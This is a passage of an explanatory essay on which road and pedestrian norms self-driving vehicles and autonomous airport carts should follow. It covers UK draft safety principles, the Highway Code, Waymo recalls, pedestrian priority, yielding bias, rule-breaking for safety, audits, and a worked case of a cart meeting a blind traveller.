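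The Department has kept that standard in the draft, and considers it a balance between keeping the roads safe and not delaying vehicles that could make them safer. It adds that nobody has defined a higher measurable standard, and that a planned United Nations regulation uses nearly the same words. Members of the public who discussed the phrase in six workshops found it somewhat ambiguous. They tended to describe such a driver by behaviour, such as spotting hazards early, and one participant suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar benchmark for lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

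The draft has ten principles, in summary:

1. Obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, the official British guide to using the road.
2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times.
3. Predict and detect hazards, and respond in good time.
4. Adapt to the road and the weather.
5. Behave predictably, in a way that other road users understand, and signal clearly.
6. Improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group.
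7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision.
8. Interact safely with the emergency services, and respond to instructions from authorised officials.
9. Drive autonomously only within the limits of the design.
10. Suit the territory where the vehicle will operate, including in any comparison with human drivers.

One respondent to an earlier call for evidence and one workshop participant suggested a numerical standard instead, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department replied that British deployments would be too small to produce statistically meaningful results for some time. This is correct, at least for deaths. Roughly five people die on British roads for every billion vehicle miles, so an operator would need about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles do no worse. The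 Department cites favourable safety results from Waymo's American robotaxis, but these cover only 56.7 million miles. They also come from cars in ordinary traffic, so they are weak evidence of how safe a shuttle would be in a crowd.

Testers can check a vehicle against a behavioural standard before anybody gets hurt, which is an advantage for slow vehicles that will never cover 600 million miles. But they must still decide how a careful and competent driver would behave in a crowded street. Principle 1 refers to the Highway Code for this, although the Code contains fewer binding rules than its name suggests.

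### Must, should and what people usually do

Tennant, Neels and colleagues (2021), in *Code, Culture, and Concrete*, separate the rules of the road into four layers. Physics limits what road users can do, law determines what they must do, official advice covers what they should do, and custom is what they tend to do. The Highway Code contains both law and advice. A driver who ignores a "must" rule commits an offence. Ignoring a "should" rule is not an offence in itself, but a court may take it into account if something goes wrong.

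The Highway Code also contains custom. The transport minister introduced the first edition, in 1931, as "a code of good manners". Many of its instructions, such as reducing speed to suit the road, the weather and the people around, still depend on judgement. Custom also contradicts the Code in places. Under rule 110, drivers should flash their headlights only to let other people know they are there, but British drivers routinely flash them to mean "after you" or, from close behind, "get out of my way".

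Tennant and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 8,971 people in 15 countries, in which 88% agreed that the road has unwritten rules. Police also allow a margin above the speed limit before they prosecute. So a developer who sets out to follow "the traffic rules" has to decide how many of these unwritten rules and tolerances to include.

These layers have never treated all road users alike. The Royal Automobile Club and the Automobile Association advertised inside the covers of the 1931 Code. Its architect, Mervyn O'Gorman, was the Royal Automobile Club's vice-chairman and argued for more control over how pedestrians crossed the road. In American cities in the 1920s, most pedestrians gave up the roadway to cars because they had little choice, and others then took this as evidence that pedestrians didn't belong there. Pedestrians still often hurry over crossings where they have the right of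 way.

That history is a reason for caution about learning norms from how people already behave around vehicles. The people who stepped aside in Sydney and Sion may have done so out of a habit that pedestrians learned over a century of sharing streets with much heavier vehicles.

Tennant and colleagues studied the Code as it stood in October 2020. Since January 2022 it has included a "hierarchy of road users", in which those who can do the most harm have the greatest responsibility to reduce danger to others. Drivers should also now give way to people waiting to cross a side road the driver is turning into. Both changes favour pedestrians, though the second is worded as advice ("should") rather than as a legal requirement.

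Tennant and colleagues expect software to merge the layers into one, make flexible rules strict, and apply the same rules everywhere. Principle 1 could have this effect. The Act's test of legality covers infractions, not advice, but the draft principle refers to the whole Highway Code without giving "should" less weight than "must". A developer who wants to be sure of authorisation may program both as hard constraints. The vehicle would then follow official advice more rigidly than any good driver does.

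Hardening could benefit pedestrians. Tennant and colleagues note that software could enforce a minimum passing distance in metres, which nobody has managed with human drivers. They also report that supporters of self-driving vehicles want people on foot to behave more predictably or carry radio tags so that vehicles can detect them, which would benefit pedestrians less. Formal models of good driving, such as the one by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, would also benefit them less. If a vehicle stays within the model's limits, its maker can argue that whoever it collided with must have been at fault, and that person may be a pedestrian who never agreed to the model.

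### Three principles in one crowded street

Suppose a self-driving shuttle is moving at 15 km/h along a busy British shopping street that vehicles and pedestrians share. Principles 1, 5 and 7 all apply to it, but they sometimes conflict.

If a woman is about to walk into a shuttle's path without looking, rule 110 allows the shuttle to flash its headlights to alert her to its presence. But she may take the flash to mean "after you", as most British drivers would mean it, and step out. The shuttle would then have obeyed principle 1 but failed principle 5, because she misunderstood its signal. She would have understood a flash inviting her to cross, but that would have gone against the Code. The simplest solution is for the shuttle to brake early without flashing. In the virtual street in Delft, nearly everybody crossed ahead of a shuttle that braked, and no rule forbids braking for a pedestrian.

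Further on, the shuttle reaches a zebra crossing with a steady stream of shoppers. The law requires it to give way to anyone already on the crossing, so it has to wait, possibly for a long time, or take another route. A human driver might edge forward until somebody hesitated. Pedestrians would recognise the move, so principle 5 arguably supports it. But the people who hesitate are likely to be the cautious ones, such as the over-55s who stopped for the shuttle in La Rochelle more often than expected, and principle 7 is meant to protect them. The law is clear enough to settle the matter at a crossing, but it is much less clear elsewhere, which is why the Law Commissions had to ask about edging through pedestrians.

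Principles 5 and 7 conflict more directly when the shuttle can recognise who is in front of it. Passing students at one metre but stopping three metres short of a man with a white cane is considerate, but people behind him can't see why the shuttle has stopped. Giving everyone three metres would be easier to predict, but the shuttle probably couldn't move in a crowd. At walking pace, an unexpected stop delays other people by only a second or two, so consideration for the man should come first. At 50 km/h with a cyclist close behind, the same stop could seriously injure someone.

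The draft doesn't rank the principles. The Secretary of State must have regard to all of them and weigh them when they conflict. But before the shuttle can move, its planner needs each principle expressed as a constraint or a penalty of some size. The developer will therefore do the ranking, and the regulator should ask to see it. The Department considered a separate principle on explainability but left it out because it thinks other parts of the scheme can cover it better. If those parts don't require developers to disclose how they ranked the principles, the company could keep the most important choice about a vehicle in a crowd private.

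Principle 6 is a partial check, because a regulator can compare the risk to different groups. But it covers only risk, so a shuttle that never touched anyone could satisfy it completely even if it made older people wait at every encounter.

### Who gives way on the pavement?

Lawmakers have been more direct about small robots, which must usually give way to people. Florida's statute, which is typical, gives a delivery robot on a pavement or crossing the rights and duties of a pedestrian, but requires it to yield to human pedestrians and not interfere with them unreasonably. An amendment to Japan's Road Traffic Act, in effect since April 2023, created a category of small remotely operated vehicles. They may travel at up to 6 km/h, generally follow the rules for pedestrians, and must give way to people on foot. The operator must notify the local authorities in advance.

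This default suits a robot delivering groceries, because the delivery can wait. The 2025 World Economic Forum piece calls it inadequate for other machines, such as a robot taking emergency supplies to a heart patient, a robotic guide dog, and an automated wheelchair whose passenger cannot steer it.

The strongest case against a rule that robots always give way is the self-driving wheelchair. When an attendant pushes a traveller through a terminal in a manual chair, other people treat the two of them as pedestrians. They wait their turn, and sometimes others let them through. If software replaces the attendant, the traveller has the same disability and the same flight to catch, but the rule would make her let everyone else go first. In a busy terminal, her chair could wait about a minute to cross a single stream of people.

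Existing law fits self-driving wheelchairs awkwardly. In California, a disabled person "operating" a self-propelled wheelchair counts as a pedestrian, but a passenger whose chair drives itself is arguably not operating it. British regulations from 1988 let powered wheelchairs use the pavement at up to 4 mph, but only while a disabled person is using the chair, with narrow exceptions such as taking it for repair. An empty chair returning to its stand wouldn't qualify. Both laws concern public pavements and roads, so neither governs the airport gate. But both attach the privilege to the person, and an airport could sensibly do the same by letting an occupied chair take its turn like any other pedestrian and making an empty one give way to everybody.

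Even if the chair had equal priority, the operator would still have to make it stop for people who haven't seen it, just as the attendant would. Priority only affects whether the chair waits for everyone to pass or joins the stream when its turn comes. Airports in Britain also have a legal duty to help disabled passengers get to their flights, and a chair that always waits could make that duty harder to meet.

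The argument is weaker for robots whose purpose people can't see. Anyone can tell whether a wheelchair is occupied, but not whether a box holds medical supplies or lunch. The World Economic Forum piece suggests marking priority robots with colours, symbols or quiet sounds, but points out that a delivery company could exaggerate how urgent its cargo was. It also raises the concern that rich customers might pay for priority. The piece doesn't test any of its ideas, but suggests trying them at airports and hospital campuses.

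Technical standards cover part of this. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included "person carrier" robots in ISO 13482, its 2014 safety standard for personal care robots, which mostly concerns physical hazards such as tipping over or failing to stop. The ISO 4448 series deals specifically with robots in public areas. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. An airport can write one into its contract with the supplier, but the airport would still have to decide who goes first.

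### When a police officer's hand overrides the signal

The law sometimes requires drivers to follow a person's gestures instead of the traffic lights. California drivers must obey traffic signals unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise or they need to avoid a collision. British drivers must also follow the directions of an officer controlling traffic. A driver who goes on green while an officer is holding up a hand to stop them therefore breaks the law.

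In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because they didn't always respond correctly to police directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a robotaxi had followed an officer's directions, something then briefly obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 4,488 recalled vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

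So the software could recognise the gesture, but it seems not to have treated an order to stop as still in force when a van passes in front of the officer. Human drivers know this without thinking. A red light is easier for software because it stays red, whereas an officer signals once and then turns to face someone else.

Police were also directing traffic when a Waymo car collided with another car in Austin in May 2026. In its crash report to NHTSA (2026), Waymo said its car stopped at the junction, waited for cross traffic to clear, and then drove in, colliding at a reported speed of 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury. The report doesn't establish whether the car misread the officers, or whether this collision led to the recall.

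An earlier Waymo recall involved a similar mistake with a clearer signal. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes robotaxis that were stopping or had stopped for such a bus, then moved off before it had switched off the lights or pulled in the arm. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal reports that most of the violations now under investigation happened after the update. The rule is written into law in some form throughout the country, but evidently that doesn't guarantee that the software will follow it.

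For its investigation, NHTSA defined the offending behaviour as passing a school bus while it is preparing to load or unload children, while it is doing so, while it is finishing, or whenever its stop arm is out. An airport testing carts could likewise define a violation over the whole encounter instead of at a single moment. A cart that stops properly for a child but sets off again too soon would then fail the test.

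In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a case with even less written guidance. The California Highway Patrol sometimes slows a motorway by weaving a patrol car across all the lanes with its lights on. The first of these "rolling road blocks" Hogan met was confusing, but Hogan slowed down and stayed behind it, like everybody else. A Waymo robotaxi tried to get past, and Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the hard shoulder. Drivers who have never heard of the manoeuvre can usually work out what the officer wants, partly by watching the other cars. The law and the convention both required cars to stay behind the patrol car, so software that could recognise and follow the convention would also have obeyed the law.

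Under draft principle 8, British vehicles would have to respond to instructions from the emergency services and "other authorised officials". This raises Hogan's question of what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. A robotaxi can look for a uniform, but in a terminal the person with a hand up may be a cleaner beside a wet floor, a gate agent, or a father whose child has run off. None of them has a police officer's powers, but a cart should stop for all three. It can be more selective about obeying a wave to go ahead, since a mistaken start could hurt someone, while a mistaken stop only causes a delay of a few seconds. Once stopped for the father, the cart should stay stopped even when a passing luggage trolley blocks its camera's view of him.

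## How should designers decide which norms to encode?

Designers have to choose many norms that the law leaves open, and they should be able to defend those choices to the people their vehicles encounter. For example, no statute requires an airport cart to stop for a father whose child has run off, so the cart's designer has to decide whether it should. In this section, "human-like" means like a human driver, except where software learns from recordings of people on foot, when it means like a pedestrian.

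### What each method can show

A designer can look for norms in five main places.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys and workshops | What people want, and why | How dangerous each option is |
| Watching people | What they do around a vehicle | Whether they do it willingly |
| Learning from recordings | Patterns too complicated to write down | Which patterns are worth copying |
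| Public consultation | Objections the designer hadn't thought of | How many people share them |
| Formal standards | How to describe and test a vehicle consistently | Who should go first in a given corridor |

Surveys are better for learning what people dislike than what would hurt them. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that 92% of respondents underestimated the number of deaths and serious injuries on UK roads in 2023. Their average guess was 11,402, less than half the official figure. People who misjudge danger this badly may still know which vehicles would make them nervous, but designers shouldn't rely on their opinions to set braking distances.

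Discussion brings out concerns that a questionnaire might miss. *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road* (Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst, 2021) reports on eight focus groups with 65 people in the Bristol area. Conversations typically began with the hope that automated vehicles would be safer than human drivers, and cyclists looked forward to vehicles that left them the recommended space. When participants worked through particular situations, one pointed out that traffic flows because drivers take chances, and that a vehicle that took none might wait at a junction "for two days". The group then asked whether software could take a calculated risk. The participants were better educated than the British population and disproportionately white and middle-aged, so the groups are weak evidence of how common each view is.

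The mix of people in each consultation session also matters. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Many drivers thought that most people drive carefully and competently, but many non-drivers disagreed and said they felt unsafe on the road. An airport should probably also hold separate sessions for cart passengers and pedestrians, because in mixed sessions it may hear mainly from the more confident group.

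Recordings of human behaviour contain more detail than anyone could put into words, but Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, give three reasons to doubt that a vehicle could work out the right behaviour from them. Collisions are so rare that no set of recordings covers all the ways they happen. The vehicle learns what people did without learning why, so it has no principle to apply in a new situation. The vehicle also can't justify its choice afterwards to an investigator or a court.

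Language models weaken the last two points somewhat, because they have learned from text that gives reasons and can produce an explanation, though not always a reliable one. Reed Mobility's *Ethical Roads* (2023) notes that human learners also differ in getting explicit instruction and already having social skills. A learner who sees her instructor stop for a man with a white cane doesn't need a thousand examples to understand why.

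The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission received 178 responses to their 2018 consultation. Developers and manufacturers sent about 15% of them and disability groups about 2%, so counting responses would give developers and manufacturers roughly seven times as much weight as disability groups. The arguments in a consultation are more useful than the counts, because a single response can be enough to alert designers to a problem. For example, one respondent warned that a system that gives essential instructions only by sound would exclude deaf drivers.

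Standards mainly help with consistency. The Department for Transport research cites ISO 34503 and the British PAS 1883, which give developers a common way to describe the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to operate. The British motor industry's trade body wanted international rules so that the UK wouldn't impose its own requirements, while groups for vulnerable road users tended to want national or local rules. A cart maker could reasonably use an international test for stopping distance and still ask each airport which side its carts should keep to.

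### When is a habit a reason?

Pedestrians in Ann Arbor keep right, which is a good reason for a cart there to keep right too. Keeping right is a convention in Lewis's sense, because people would be content to keep left instead if others did. Some drivers creep forward at crossings until the person waiting gives up, but this habit is not a convention in that sense and is a poor reason for a cart to do the same.

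A designer can ask what would happen if everybody switched to the opposite habit. If all walkers kept left, nobody would be worse off once they got used to it. But if all drivers stopped for people waiting at crossings instead of creeping forward, pedestrians would gain and drivers would lose a few seconds. Creeping therefore settles a conflict of interest in the drivers' favour, and the fact that it is common doesn't show that it is fair.

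Creeping forward can be easier to defend away from marked crossings, where the pedestrian has priority and creeping works by making her doubt it. A driver who edges out of a side road is dealing with other drivers, who are about as well protected and will need the same favour at some point. A cart that creeps along a corridor where nobody has priority, and stops short of everyone, has few other ways to signal that it needs to get through.

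Drivers also yield to some pedestrians more readily than others. *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, a Smithsonian magazine article by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, cites research from Portland in which Black pedestrians were passed by twice as many cars as white pedestrians and waited a third longer to cross.

In a hypothetical example, each driver stops for a white pedestrian with a probability of 60% and for a Black pedestrian with a probability of 43%. On average, 0.67 cars would pass the white pedestrian before one stopped, and 1.33 would pass the Black pedestrian. Software that stopped as often as these drivers do would reproduce the gap. Software that always did what most drivers do would stop for every white pedestrian and for no Black pedestrian. Following the majority is sensible when choosing a side of the corridor, but here it would make the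 bias worse. This could happen even if the designer never labelled anybody's race, because skin colour is visible in the camera image.

Similarly, crowds often part for somebody who walks fast and doesn't look like stopping. A cart that learned from recordings of pedestrians, or from its own journey times, could learn that speed opens a path. This habit isn't arbitrary either, because it favours people in a hurry, whereas parting for slow walkers would favour older travellers. People tolerate it partly because it is occasional. Most people will step aside for one man running to his gate, but they would have to step aside all day for a fleet of carts that relied on the same reaction.

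Manufacturers may have a commercial reason to copy such habits. Fox told the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission about informal conversations with a car maker whose brand is associated with "assertiveness and masculinity". The company, which Fox didn't name, had shown some interest in how its cars might reflect that character when negotiating with other road users. Informal interest doesn't show that the company was developing such a car, but the incentive is clear, because an assertive car would save its buyer time by making other road users wait.

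Reed and colleagues would let products differ according to "brand values", within limits set by government. That seems harmless for the sound of a chime or the smoothness of a turn, but how readily a vehicle gives way should be the same for every brand.

### What the British draft would filter out

Draft principle 10 of the British safety statement, which builds on the review by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, addresses part of this problem. Under it, data from human drivers used to judge whether a vehicle travels safely should come from comparable places and circumstances, and should sufficiently represent drivers in Great Britain who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules".

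This filter would exclude recordings of drunk drivers, people looking at their phones, habitual speeders and drivers who cross a solid white line to get past a queue. A company couldn't defend a vehicle that speeds by showing that most people speed. The filter would also exclude American recordings, at least where the roads differ enough to matter.

Using data only from drivers who follow traffic rules would not remove unfair habits that break no rule. In Britain, the Highway Code advises drivers to give way to people waiting at the kerb of a zebra crossing, but the law does not require it. A driver who regularly failed to give way to Black pedestrians waiting there might still count as following the rules, depending on whether "rules" includes that advice. Drivers who frighten people out of the way at a lawful speed would also stay in the data.

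The filter could also remove good driving. If a driver crosses a white line to avoid a child, a simple check for violations would delete one of the most instructive moments in the recording. It also isn't obvious how much to delete. If a driver breaks a rule in one minute out of 20 on average, only about 36% of her 20-minute trips contain no breach. Removing every driver with a breach would leave almost nobody, but removing only the offending minutes would keep a bad driver's other habits.

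The wording is about judging safety. It doesn't clearly cover the recordings a developer uses for training, and it doesn't cover pedestrians. The designer of a cart that learns from people on foot would have to write a separate filter, for example one that removes clips in which somebody had to jump aside.

### Should cars copy drivers, or drivers copy cars?

Automated cars optimize each trip by their designers' measure and keep strictly to the rules, while people drive well enough to get where they are going and bend the rules. As a result, each misjudges the other. Philosophers who study this mixed traffic distinguish three remedies: making the cars more like human drivers, keeping a person involved in difficult situations, or making human drivers more like the cars.

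Some philosophers complain that the debate has concentrated on making automated cars drive more like humans. One consultant proposed "naughty software" that would break rules where many people do. The philosophers argue that copying an illegal or immoral habit only spreads it, and that human drivers could adapt instead, using speed limiters and locks that stop a drunk person from starting the car. Some drivers would object that this takes away their freedom, but the philosophers reply that nobody had a legal or moral freedom to speed. They also argue that once a much safer way to drive exists, people who keep to the old way should take extra precautions.

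Following the rules strictly can also be dangerous. Reed and colleagues cite a study in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be hit from behind, probably in part because of where and when they stopped. Most drivers don't have a speed limiter yet, so designers have to account for how people drive now. This is a good reason to brake earlier and more gently, which breaks no rule, but it hardly justifies speeding.

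Adapting people to machines works much less well for pedestrians than for drivers. Drivers create most of the danger, so restricting them is reasonable, but pedestrians create very little and never agreed to share the floor with a cart. Researchers have tested wearable devices that could warn pedestrians about traffic by vibrating, but an airport that relied on these would be making travellers carry equipment to accommodate the carts. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a report for the European Commission by Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, argues instead that vehicles should adapt to vulnerable road users, and may have to treat them differently in order to protect them equally.

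In an airport terminal, staff who drive ordinary golf carts should drive more like the autonomous ones. An airport could set the same speed limit for both kinds of cart, so that travellers have only one kind of behaviour to learn. It is harder to keep a person involved in operating an autonomous cart, because this is fair only if that person can cope, and many passengers book a cart because they can't.

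### Everyday choices and tragic ones

In a trolley case, a collision is unavoidable, the vehicle can still choose whom to harm, and the result of each choice is certain. In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) doubts that such cases are a good model for the ethics of autonomous vehicles. A vehicle that can't avoid a collision has often lost the control it would need to choose. If it is moving slowly enough to keep control, the harms are unequal, because a pedestrian may die where a passenger would only be injured. A cart in a concourse nearly always moves this slowly.

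Himmelreich also thinks that trolley cases prompt the wrong kind of answer. They concern what one person ought to do, whereas a fleet's software needs an arrangement that people can live under even though they disagree about morality. He therefore prefers ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view. As he writes in Smithsonian magazine, "Algorithms become policy." If 18 autonomous wheelchairs each met 500 people a day, they would have about 3.3 million encounters a year, and a norm that made people wait one second longer at each encounter would add more than 900 hours of waiting.

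He concedes that trolley cases are useful for teaching and for studying moral principles. He also doesn't dismiss them for being rare, because rare events happen over enough journeys.

The best reply is probably Krügel and Uhl's *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2022), which argues that vehicles constantly distribute risk between road users, and that a simple rule such as "hitting the brakes" doesn't avoid the question of who should bear it. Suppose a cart passes between an old man by the wall and two children on the other side. Moving ten centimetres further from the man brings it ten centimetres closer to the children. If it brakes hard instead, a frail passenger may slide off the seat. On this view, the trolley problem arises in ordinary driving, but with small and uncertain risks. That is compatible with Himmelreich's choice of examples, but it means that designers who concentrate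 on everyday situations must still decide who should bear a risk.

### Breaking a rule for safety

Safety, mobility and compliance with the traffic code are usually compatible. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) covers scenarios in which they conflict. A human driver may enter a junction on red to let an ambulance through, and the police are unlikely to prosecute. Reed and colleagues argue that automated vehicles need similar discretion, because strict compliance won't always be the safest course. They examine speeding and mounting the pavement as test cases.

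One proposal is an "ethical goal function", a mathematical description of what society expects from a vehicle. Government bodies would define it with input from citizens, and could vary it by region and update it with experience. The vehicle would estimate the risks of obeying and breaking a rule, and break it only if that was safer. This answers a common objection to rule-breaking machines, that engineers would be overruling laws voters had indirectly approved.

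A more practical objection is that the estimates may be wrong. Suppose a vehicle estimates the chance of injury at two in 10,000 if it follows the rule and one in 10,000 if it breaks it. If either figure could be off by a factor of three, either option could be the safer one. Other people expect the vehicle to follow the rule, and Reed and colleagues themselves stress that a vehicle must be predictable. It should therefore break a rule only when the advantage is clearly larger than the likely error.

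Carts need less discretion to break rules than cars do, since a slow cart can usually stop. But stopping isn't always safe. Designers should plan in advance for a cart confined to a marked lane to leave it if a medical team needs to get past.

### Whose norms count?

A cart's passengers have chosen to ride and benefit from a quick trip, while pedestrians bear most of the risk without being transported. This is a reason to let pedestrians' views decide how close a cart may come to them, and to give passengers more say about the ride itself. It doesn't settle how long a passenger should wait, particularly a disabled passenger who has no other way to reach the gate.

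Local people and visitors differ mainly in how much they can learn about the carts. A shop assistant who crosses the concourse ten times a day will soon know how the carts behave, but a visitor may meet only one in her life and may come from a country where people pass on the other side. The designer can have the carts pass on the side local people use, since most people there expect it, but nobody's safety should depend on knowing that convention.

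The people a cart could hurt most easily are often missing from the evidence. If one traveller in 100 had severe sight loss, a random sample of 116 people, the size of the Waterloo survey, would have a 31% chance of including none. The survey's questions also relied on overhead sketches, so a blind person could hardly have answered them, and it had no participants under 18, so a larger sample wouldn't have helped much. A designer has to recruit blind people deliberately, and learn about children by watching them and talking to their parents.

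The Disabled Persons Transport Advisory Committee told the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that automated vehicles must not cause the same unease as shared spaces that rely on eye contact.

Designers can let a cart leave more room for people who need it, as long as it never goes below a minimum level of safety for anyone else. The developer FiveAI suggested such a minimum, which everyone would get even if the vehicle didn't treat all groups identically. This principle suits everyday driving better than the German ethics rule that the University of York raised with the Commissions, which forbids distinctions based on age, gender or physical or mental constitution. The German rule comes from guidelines about unavoidable accidents, where it stops a car from choosing whom to hit by age. Applied to everyday driving, it would forbid a cart to leave more room for a toddler.

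The research group Driverless Futures pointed out that sorting people into categories can be objectionable even when the software does it accurately. A man of 70 may not want a cart to treat him as infirm. Where possible, the cart should respond to what somebody does, such as walking slowly or not turning round. It can also respond to a white cane, because people carry one partly to tell others that they can't see.

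### Audits and published policies

People outside the company can check these choices only if they can see them. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked whether the data that developers use to train automated vehicles should be audited. Of the 115 respondents who engaged with the question, 69 said yes, six said no, and 40 commented on the difficulties without taking a side. The commissions also asked whether developers should have to publish their ethics policies. Again 115 people or organisations replied, and 71 were in favour, 11 were against and 33 gave some other answer.

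Fox supported audits because of the risk of stereotyping. Age or gender might help a vehicle predict how assertive a pedestrian will be, and skin colour could even be statistically correlated with assertiveness. Early indications were that older people may be more assertive because they expect drivers to give way. A vehicle that used such predictions would brake sooner for an assertive old man and might press harder on a timid pedestrian. More accurate predictions could therefore lead to worse treatment of some people.

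The objections were mostly practical. The motor manufacturers' trade body said training data are commercially sensitive, and that assessors should look at outcomes instead. The developer Propelmee explained that some of the data no longer exist, such as the steering corrections a person makes while training a car. Transport Systems Catapult, a research centre, noted that bias can also come from labels, the structure of the algorithm or the definition of success.

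These are good reasons not to rely on an audit alone, but an auditor could still look at the data to see who is missing, then run the finished software through the same scene with different people in it. If the cart leaves a metre for one man and half a metre for another standing in the same place, the auditor has found the problem without reading any code.

Richard Morris, who worked at the innovation agency Innovate UK and replied in a personal capacity, suggested that a company's published ethics policy should describe how it expects its system to behave in difficult scenarios, in enough detail for an accident investigator to use. This was a good answer to critics who expected such policies to be vague or to turn into publicity. If the vehicle behaved as described and the result was unacceptable, the company should change its policy. If it behaved in some other way, there is probably a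 fault. Participants in the Department for Transport workshops said they distrusted information straight from manufacturers and put more trust in independent certification, so someone other than the manufacturer should check whether the vehicle follows the policy.

### A procedure, and a hard case

A designer could defend a set of norms chosen in this order:

1. Set the safety limits, such as a speed from which the cart can stop within the clear floor ahead. No convention or timetable may override them.
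2. Apply the law and the building's published rules, and write down when safety justifies an exception.
3. Work out who bears the cost of each remaining choice. Give everyone the same minimum protection, and more to people who can't see, hear or dodge the cart.
4. Adopt a local convention if people in that building keep it and the opposite one would serve them equally well.
5. Try the result with the people whom the surveys and recordings missed, publish the expected behaviour, and compare it with the cart's log.

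Suppose carts in an airport terminal overtake on the left. A woman with a white cane is standing on the left, beside the wall she has been following. A dense stream of travellers fills the right, and a cart carrying a passenger with a flight to catch comes up behind her.

The safety limits come first, so the cart slows to walking pace. At that speed, with the gentle braking assumed earlier, it can stop in about 80 centimetres, and it should start braking well before it is that close to the person. It does this whether or not its camera has recognised the cane, because anyone standing still with their back to a cart may not know it is there.

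The airport's rule gives carts the left side only to organise traffic. It doesn't entitle a cart to move a person who is already there, and the airport still has to take reasonable care of her.

Getting out of the way would also be harder and riskier for her than for others. She can't see a projected path or a slight change of course. A chime wouldn't tell her which way to go, and might send her into the stream of people. If she leaves the wall, she may lose her bearings. The cart should therefore adjust to her.

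The convention now matters mainly because the travellers on the right expect carts on the left, so an abrupt move to the right would surprise them. The cart signals, waits for a gap, joins the stream at walking pace and passes her with plenty of room. If no gap appears, it stays a few metres back with its motor quietly audible. After perhaps 20 seconds, a staff member could speak to her through the cart, explain what is behind her and ask whether she would like help.

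The passenger may be disabled too, and has a fair complaint if this happens often, but lost minutes are much easier to make up for than an injury. The airport can send the cart a few minutes earlier, and the cart can tell her why it is waiting.

The designer may still be wrong to let a large machine pass blind travellers without an announcement. Some might prefer a short one, such as "cart passing on your right", while others might find it embarrassing. Recordings of sighted pedestrians can't reveal what blind travellers prefer, so the airport should invite them to try both versions before it chooses one.

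The published policy could then state that a cart gives up its side to anyone standing there who hasn't turned round. If the log shows carts waiting at the same wall every day, the airport may do better to move them to the other side of the corridor, since blind travellers use that wall to find their way.
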